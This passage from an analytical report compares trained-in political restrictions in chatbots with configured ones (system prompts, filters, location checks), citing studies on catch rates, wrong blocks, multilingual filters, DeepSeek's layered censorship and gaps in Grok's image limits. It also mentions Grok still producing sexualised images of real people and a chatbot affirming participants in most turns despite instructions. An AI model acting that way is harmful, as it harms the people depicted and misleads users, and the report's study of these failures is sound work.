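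The restriction on Taiwan was the least contained. CEIAS found substantial official Chinese content in 81% of 160 answers about it, and even Qwen, which otherwise strayed little, failed 97.5% of the time. When asked only about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began its answer with the claim that the island belongs to China.

CEIAS began its study after Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that DeepSeek omitted key information and inserted Chinese propaganda when discussing Estonia's security. An Estonian student asking about her country's defence has little reason to expect Beijing's view in the answer.

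## Whether configured restrictions are more reliable

A restriction trained into a model can affect subjects, languages and countries that its developer had no reason to restrict. Configuring restrictions directly would avoid much of this if it worked as intended, but system prompts, filters and location checks sometimes fail too. A filter that blocks almost every forbidden question may also block thousands of lawful ones.

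### Five measures

| Measure | What a tester would count |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | The share of requests on the banned subject that the restriction affects |
| Wrong blocks | The share of lawful requests that it also affects |
| Confinement | The share of requests from other countries that it leaves alone |
| Stability | How far the other results change when the company edits the rule or replaces the model |
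| Visibility | The share of restricted answers that carry a notice, and whether an auditor can trace each one to a written rule |

A tester has to report the catch rate together with the number of wrong blocks, because a filter that blocks everything has a perfect catch rate. People will disagree about which measure matters most. A government that wants to suppress a subject cares about the catch rate, while a user abroad cares about whether the restriction stays confined to its region. Someone who thinks the law is unjust won't count a high catch rate as a success. "Reliable" therefore means only that a restriction does what its written terms describe.

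Researchers have often measured catch rates and wrong blocks but rarely visibility. Most of their tests use general safety rules about subjects such as weapons and self-harm, so it is somewhat uncertain how the tools would handle political rules.

### How consistently models follow system prompts

Models usually obey a single clear instruction. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested this with invented rules, such as classifying any medical note containing the word "saffron" as urgent, whatever the patient's symptoms. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed these rules 85% to 96% of the time.

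Many of the errors involved words that contained the trigger. When the trigger was "velvet" and the note mentioned "velvetwood", the models were right only 28% to 31% of the time. Similarly, an instruction to avoid an opposition party called Dawn might make a chatbot refuse a question about buses to Dawnside.

Results get worse as rules accumulate. For *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), researchers asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules at once, most of them about words to include or avoid. By 80 rules, no model ever followed all of them. This sounds worse than it is. If a model follows each rule with probability *r*, independently of the others, it follows all *N* rules with probability

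*P = rᴺ*

A model that obeys each rule 95% of the time (*r*) would obey all 80 rules (*N*) in only about 1.7% of essays (*P*). Few requests would involve 80 political rules, but an operator would still do better to load only the rules for the user's country than to put every country's rules in one prompt.

A chatbot can fail when even two rules apply to the same question. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) points out that test questions are usually based on one rule each, although an answer may have to include what one rule allows and leave out what another forbids. For example, if a user in Velmora asks who faces charges over the bridge shooting, and for what, the chatbot should give the charges but not the officers' names. A chatbot that handles each part correctly on its own might still refuse the combined question.

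A political restriction also has to hold when the user asks for what it forbids, and system prompts are weak in such conflicts. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that handle both images and text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the highest overall score for following system messages, at only 36.2%. The best open models scored 16.6%, and only 3.6% when the system message conflicted with the user's request. Adding a system message also made the models worse at the tasks themselves, with Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy falling from 83.1% to 52.4%.

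These scores are far below those for single code words, probably because the instructions were much more demanding. An operator can't assume either result applies to its own rule, so it would have to test that rule directly.

### How filters perform across languages

A separate filter doesn't rely on the main model's obedience, but it has to understand the user's language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open filter for incoming requests, which its developers trained on 46 languages. The version with 4 billion parameters produced these results:

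| Languages | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7% | 16.1% |
| Other European languages, Turkish and Hebrew | 98.7% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 98.1% | 17.6% |
| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 97.4% | 17.8% |
| Hindi, Tamil and six other South Asian languages | 90.7% | 60.7% |
| Thai, Burmese and four other South-East Asian languages | 88.0% | 52.6% |

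In the last two groups, the filter blocked more than half of the harmless requests and missed more of the harmful ones. The gap with English may be even wider, since the paper elsewhere gives an English wrong-block rate of 2.4%. However, the developers wrote many of the harmless requests to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer wrong blocks.

Such errors can arise from the filter's training data. For an earlier version, the developers had translated only harmful requests into other languages, so the filter learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger and blocked the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Adding harmless translations reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and the developers think the South Asian and South-East Asian languages still have too few good examples.

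More training text in the right languages helps. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared two filters built on the same model, using a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed requests and wrong blocks. The filter trained on several languages averaged 81.7 across those languages, and the one trained on English averaged 64.2.

Covering a language isn't always enough, because words can mean different things in countries that share it. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a filter tuned for Taiwan, where political terms, internet slang and mixed Mandarin and Hokkien are especially difficult. The same problem could affect a Gulf service. HaloGuard's developers trained it on Modern Standard Arabic, so its good Arabic score is weak evidence that it handles Emirati dialect well. The developers also acknowledge that it only partly covers requests that mix two languages.

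A single written rule could therefore treat a Tamil speaker much more harshly than an English speaker, without anyone intending it. But this isn't a reason to prefer training. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reviews evidence that models' own safeguards also tend to weaken outside English, and that post-training often improves models' behaviour more in languages with plenty of text than in those with little.

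### Filters that read a written rule

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a national speech rule. They extracted rules from 17 regulatory documents and wrote test material directly in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Chinese and Turkish. They then gave the relevant rule to two filters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and their own BabelGuard.

| Material | gpt-oss-safeguard caught | gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly blocked | BabelGuard caught | BabelGuard wrongly blocked |
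|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 94% | 27% | 99% | 6% |
| Requests in professional or official language | 72% | 0% | 97% | 19% |
| Borderline answers | 44% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

BabelGuard had an advantage because its makers had trained it on requests written from the same rules and templates as the test requests. The test was also easier for both filters than real use would be, because a real service would first have to find the relevant rule. Without the rule, OpenAI's standard moderation tool caught only about 1% of the simple requests, so a company can't expect a general safety filter to enforce a particular country's law.

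Both filters missed more than half of the borderline answers that broke a rule. People found these answers difficult too. Individual annotators agreed with the official label 73% of the time for answers, compared with 88% for simple requests. A law against distorting the history of a war would produce far more borderline cases than a court order that bans four names.

BabelGuard performed almost equally well in all 13 settings. This doesn't contradict the HaloGuard results, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test any languages with little training text.

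### When the rule or the model changes

Supporters of direct configuration say that an operator can change a rule without retraining anything. To test how well a filter applies a new rule, Zhao and colleagues left a tenth of the rules out of BabelGuard's initial training. The table shows the share of violations of those rules that it caught:

| Material | Rule not supplied | Rule supplied in writing | Rule supplied after training on it |
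|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 65% | 77% | 99% |
| Requests in professional or official language | 56% | 72% | 96% |
| Borderline answers | 27% | 42% | 50% |

Giving the filter the new rule helped it catch violations and reduced wrong blocks, but it caught many more violations after its makers trained it on the rule. An operator can therefore add a rule in minutes but may need to retrain the filter to enforce it well. Retraining the filter is still less disruptive than retraining the main model.

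A company can keep its filters and location rules when it replaces the main model, but it needs to retest its system prompts. In one family of open models, adherence to system messages that conflicted with the user's request fell from 19.1% in the smallest version to 8.4% in the largest. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* attributes this drop to the larger models being more ready to follow users. The comparison is between model sizes, not successive releases, but it suggests that an upgrade could make a system prompt less effective.

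Trained restrictions can also change, as the refusal rates of successive Qwen models did. It is reasonable to expect configured restrictions to be more stable, but none of these studies tested this by following one through several real updates. A new model might, for instance, phrase a forbidden answer in a way the old filter misses.

### How accurate location checks are

*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) used 37,302 observations from known locations in 175 countries to check four databases that match internet addresses to places. Each database gave the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases.

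Accuracy was much lower in some places than in others. Many errors occurred between neighbouring countries, such as Germany and France, and two databases placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. A location rule could therefore fail often in a small country whose people rely on satellite internet, even though average accuracy worldwide is good.

The databases were also much less precise within countries. On mobile networks, the typical error was between 179 and 207 kilometres, compared with 3 to 16 on fixed lines. With such data, a service could apply a national restriction fairly well, but would often misapply a law that covers only one state or province.

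Nabi and colleagues excluded addresses that appeared in several places, partly to remove virtual private networks, which can make a user seem to be in another country. Their figure therefore measures ordinary mistakes and leaves out people who hide their location on purpose. Such people may be much more common in a country that restricts popular subjects.

### A worked example

Suppose people in one country send a chatbot 1 million prompts, and 1% of them concern a banned subject. Suppose also that a filter catches 95% of those prompts and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

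| Prompts | Total | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the banned subject | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| On other subjects | 990,000 | 9,900 | 980,100 |

More than half of the 19,400 blocks are mistakes, even though the filter is wrong about only one lawful prompt in a hundred. This happens because lawful prompts are 99 times as common. If *p* is the share of prompts on the banned subject, *c* is the catch rate and *w* is the wrong-block rate, then the share of blocks that are correct is

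*cp / [cp + w(1 − p)]*

In this case, about 49% of blocks are correct. Raising the catch rate to 100% would increase that share to only 50%, but cutting the wrong-block rate to 0.1% would increase it to 91%. An operator that wants to protect lawful speech should therefore concentrate on reducing wrong blocks.

Now suppose that people in other countries send 20 million prompts in the same language, again with 1%, or 200,000, on the banned subject. A restriction trained into the model for the whole language, with the same catch rate, affects 190,000 of them. If a location rule mistakenly places 1% of foreign users in the restricted country, 2,000 of these prompts reach the filter, and it blocks 1,900. If both methods also have the same error rate on lawful prompts, the trained restriction affects another 198,000 foreign prompts and the location rule another 1,980.

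The location rule affects a hundredth as many foreign prompts because it misplaces one foreign user in a hundred. The actual rate for most countries could be lower, since the errors Nabi and colleagues found put users in many countries.

However, location errors also let some users inside the country avoid the restriction. If the service places 1% of the country's own users abroad, the filter catches 9,405 prompts on the banned subject instead of 9,500. If 20% appear to be abroad, it catches 7,600. A government that cares mainly about the catch rate might prefer the trained restriction.

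The example also assumes that everyone who writes in the language gets the restricted model. A company could instead train a separate adaptation and load it only for users in one country, which would confine the restriction just as effectively as the filter does. Much of the filter's advantage in this example comes from applying the restriction by country, whether or not it is in the weights.

### DeepSeek's two layers

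DeepSeek combines both methods. In early 2025, users of its app reported that answers on sensitive subjects began to appear and then vanished, replaced by a message that the subject was beyond the chatbot's scope. An output filter would have this effect if it checked the text while the model was still writing. R1, the model behind the app, is restricted even without this filter.

The filter catches some of what the model misses. If the model restricts a share *a* of forbidden requests and the filter catches a share *b* of the rest, together they catch

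*1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)*

Suppose a model blocks 80% of the requests it should and a filter blocks 90%. If their misses are independent, together they block 98%. Using both also increases wrongful blocking. If each layer wrongly restricts 1% of lawful requests, the two together can restrict nearly 2%.

Tests of the finished service can't show whether a restriction comes from the model or from the software around it, although Liu and colleagues found that models with downloadable weights also responded differently to requests about China. A researcher could estimate the effect of DeepSeek's software by sending the same questions to the app and to a downloaded copy of the same model. Any additional restrictions in the app would probably come from its filters or system prompt.

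The layers also differ in visibility. A user who sees an answer vanish knows something happened to it, even if DeepSeek never meant to notify them, while a stock statement from the model looks like an ordinary answer.

### Grok's image block

X's restrictions on Grok in January 2026 show how a location rule can fall short. TechSpot reported that X at first only stopped free users from editing images through public replies to the chatbot, and the feature remained available elsewhere. On 14 January, X announced a worldwide ban on editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing and a location rule for generating such images. The rule covered the Grok account and "Grok in X" in places where the images were illegal, according to the statement quoted by DW.

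That wording didn't mention Grok's separate website and app. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* that the editing tool still worked there the next morning, and that free users could also reach it through a button on X.

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then tested the Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok made sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 attempts about two weeks later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly identical requests.

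These tests show that the new limits covered too few of the ways to reach the image tool. A restriction in the model's weights would have applied whichever button or app people used. A company can get the same coverage from a filter, but only if every request passes through it. The tests don't measure the accuracy of X's location check. TechSpot names Britain as one of the places where the rule applied, but its article doesn't separate British attempts from American ones, and the reporters used the chatbot rather than its public account on X.

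Outsiders also couldn't easily check the location rule, because X didn't list the places where it applied. Only seven of the 24 attempts that didn't produce a sexualised image returned a message that the request was inappropriate. Others led to a generic error, no response or pictures of different people, and the reporters couldn't always tell why.

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok entirely, which stopped lawful uses as well as unlawful ones. Nine months later, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, was still reporting on its Grok investigation in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

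### Where direct configuration does worse

Direct configuration doesn't apply to downloaded copies of an open model, and Albergotti suggests that people in countries with strict censorship may choose such models for this reason. Restrictions in the weights remain in downloaded copies, but Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most weren't the hardest to get around.

Direct configuration is also a poor way to control subtle framing. Filters can detect names much more easily than slanted wording, as the results for borderline answers suggest. System prompts have a similar weakness. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a chatbot that guided participants in a randomised trial through reflection exercises. The chatbot adjusted the length of its replies as instructed. But although its prompt told it not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions,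 it affirmed what participants had said in 51.7% of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%.

A ministry that used a system prompt to ask for a slightly more patriotic tone might therefore get uneven results. Training could probably produce a more consistent slant, as the Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues suggests. This gives users reason to welcome the weakness of system prompts and to look more closely at what companies train into their models.

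An operator can also hide a configured rule, and a hidden filter can be harder to study than a hidden restriction in the weights. Researchers can download an open model and study it for as long as they like, but they can't inspect a filter on someone else's server, and the operator can change it after they finish testing.

Even an honest operator's records may have gaps. BabelGuard correctly identified the violated rule for 95% of the simple requests that broke one, but for only 44% of the borderline answers. Auditors who relied on its records would miss many of the cases they most needed to examine.

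### A direct comparison

Training can also achieve a high catch rate, as the Taiwan experiment by Naseh and colleagues showed. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes a small Llama model trained to decline questions on blacklisted subjects, including real-life politics. The model correctly restricted more than 99% of such questions overall, although its accuracy fell from 92% to 84% on one dataset.

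Models are harder to train to follow broader rules. *SpecEval* (2025) measured how often models followed their own developers' published rules for behaviour. The scores were 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Those models are now old, and other AI models judged their compliance, but the results suggest that training a model on a written rule doesn't ensure the model will follow it.

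None of these studies trains a restriction into one copy of a model, configures the same restriction for another copy and compares the two. Unless someone has done this elsewhere, the claim that direct configuration is more reliable depends on separate tests with different models, rules and languages.

The Velmoran court order would make a good test case, because an experiment with invented officers wouldn't keep real information from anyone. Researchers could start with one open model and give every copy the same invented news reports about the bridge shooting. They would then prepare six versions:

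| Version | Restriction | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | None | Nobody |
| Trained, worldwide | In the weights | All users |
| Trained, by country | In a separate set of weights | Users placed in Velmora |
| System prompt, by country | In standing instructions | Users placed in Velmora |
| Filter, worldwide | In a separate program | All users |
| Filter, by country | In a separate program | Users placed in Velmora |

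Lin recommends asking which behaviours change when a developer adds or removes fine-tuning but keeps the external filters the same. This design does that, and also changes the filter while keeping the weights the same. Comparing the two trained versions would show how much the location rule contributes. Comparing the trained and filtered versions for Velmora would show whether keeping the restriction out of the weights helps.

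The researchers should train the model and the filter on the same examples, so that neither has an advantage from its training data. Their test questions would cover the banned names, related subjects that the order permits, such as the number of deaths, and unrelated subjects. They would ask these questions in several languages, including a dialect and a language with little training text, and from simulated locations inside and outside Velmora. Some simulated locations should be wrong, to match the errors in real location databases.

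They would also have to compare wrong blocks at the same catch rate. They could adjust the filter's threshold, and vary the number of restricted examples used in training, until each version caught about 95% of the questions about the names. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrong-block rates *w₁* and *w₂* at the usual 5% significance level, each version would need about

*n = 7.84 × [w₁(1 − w₁) + w₂(1 − w₂)] / (w₁ − w₂)²*

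lawful questions in each language. Telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 2% takes about 2,300. A test with 50 or 100 questions could easily miss this difference, which would affect thousands of people on a popular service.

To measure stability, the researchers would move each restriction to the next release of the model and record how much work it took to restore the original results. They would then lift the court order, remove the restriction from each version and check whether any of its effects remained. To measure visibility, they could show answers to people who didn't know which version had produced them and ask whether anything was missing. Separately, auditors would receive the records a company might keep and try to identify the rule behind each restricted answer.

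If the filter for Velmora wrongly blocked fewer lawful questions than the trained version did, that would be good evidence for keeping restrictions out of the weights. If they did equally well, the location rule would account for most of the benefit to users abroad. A company could then use a trained restriction without affecting many foreign users, as long as it never released those weights or served them outside the country.
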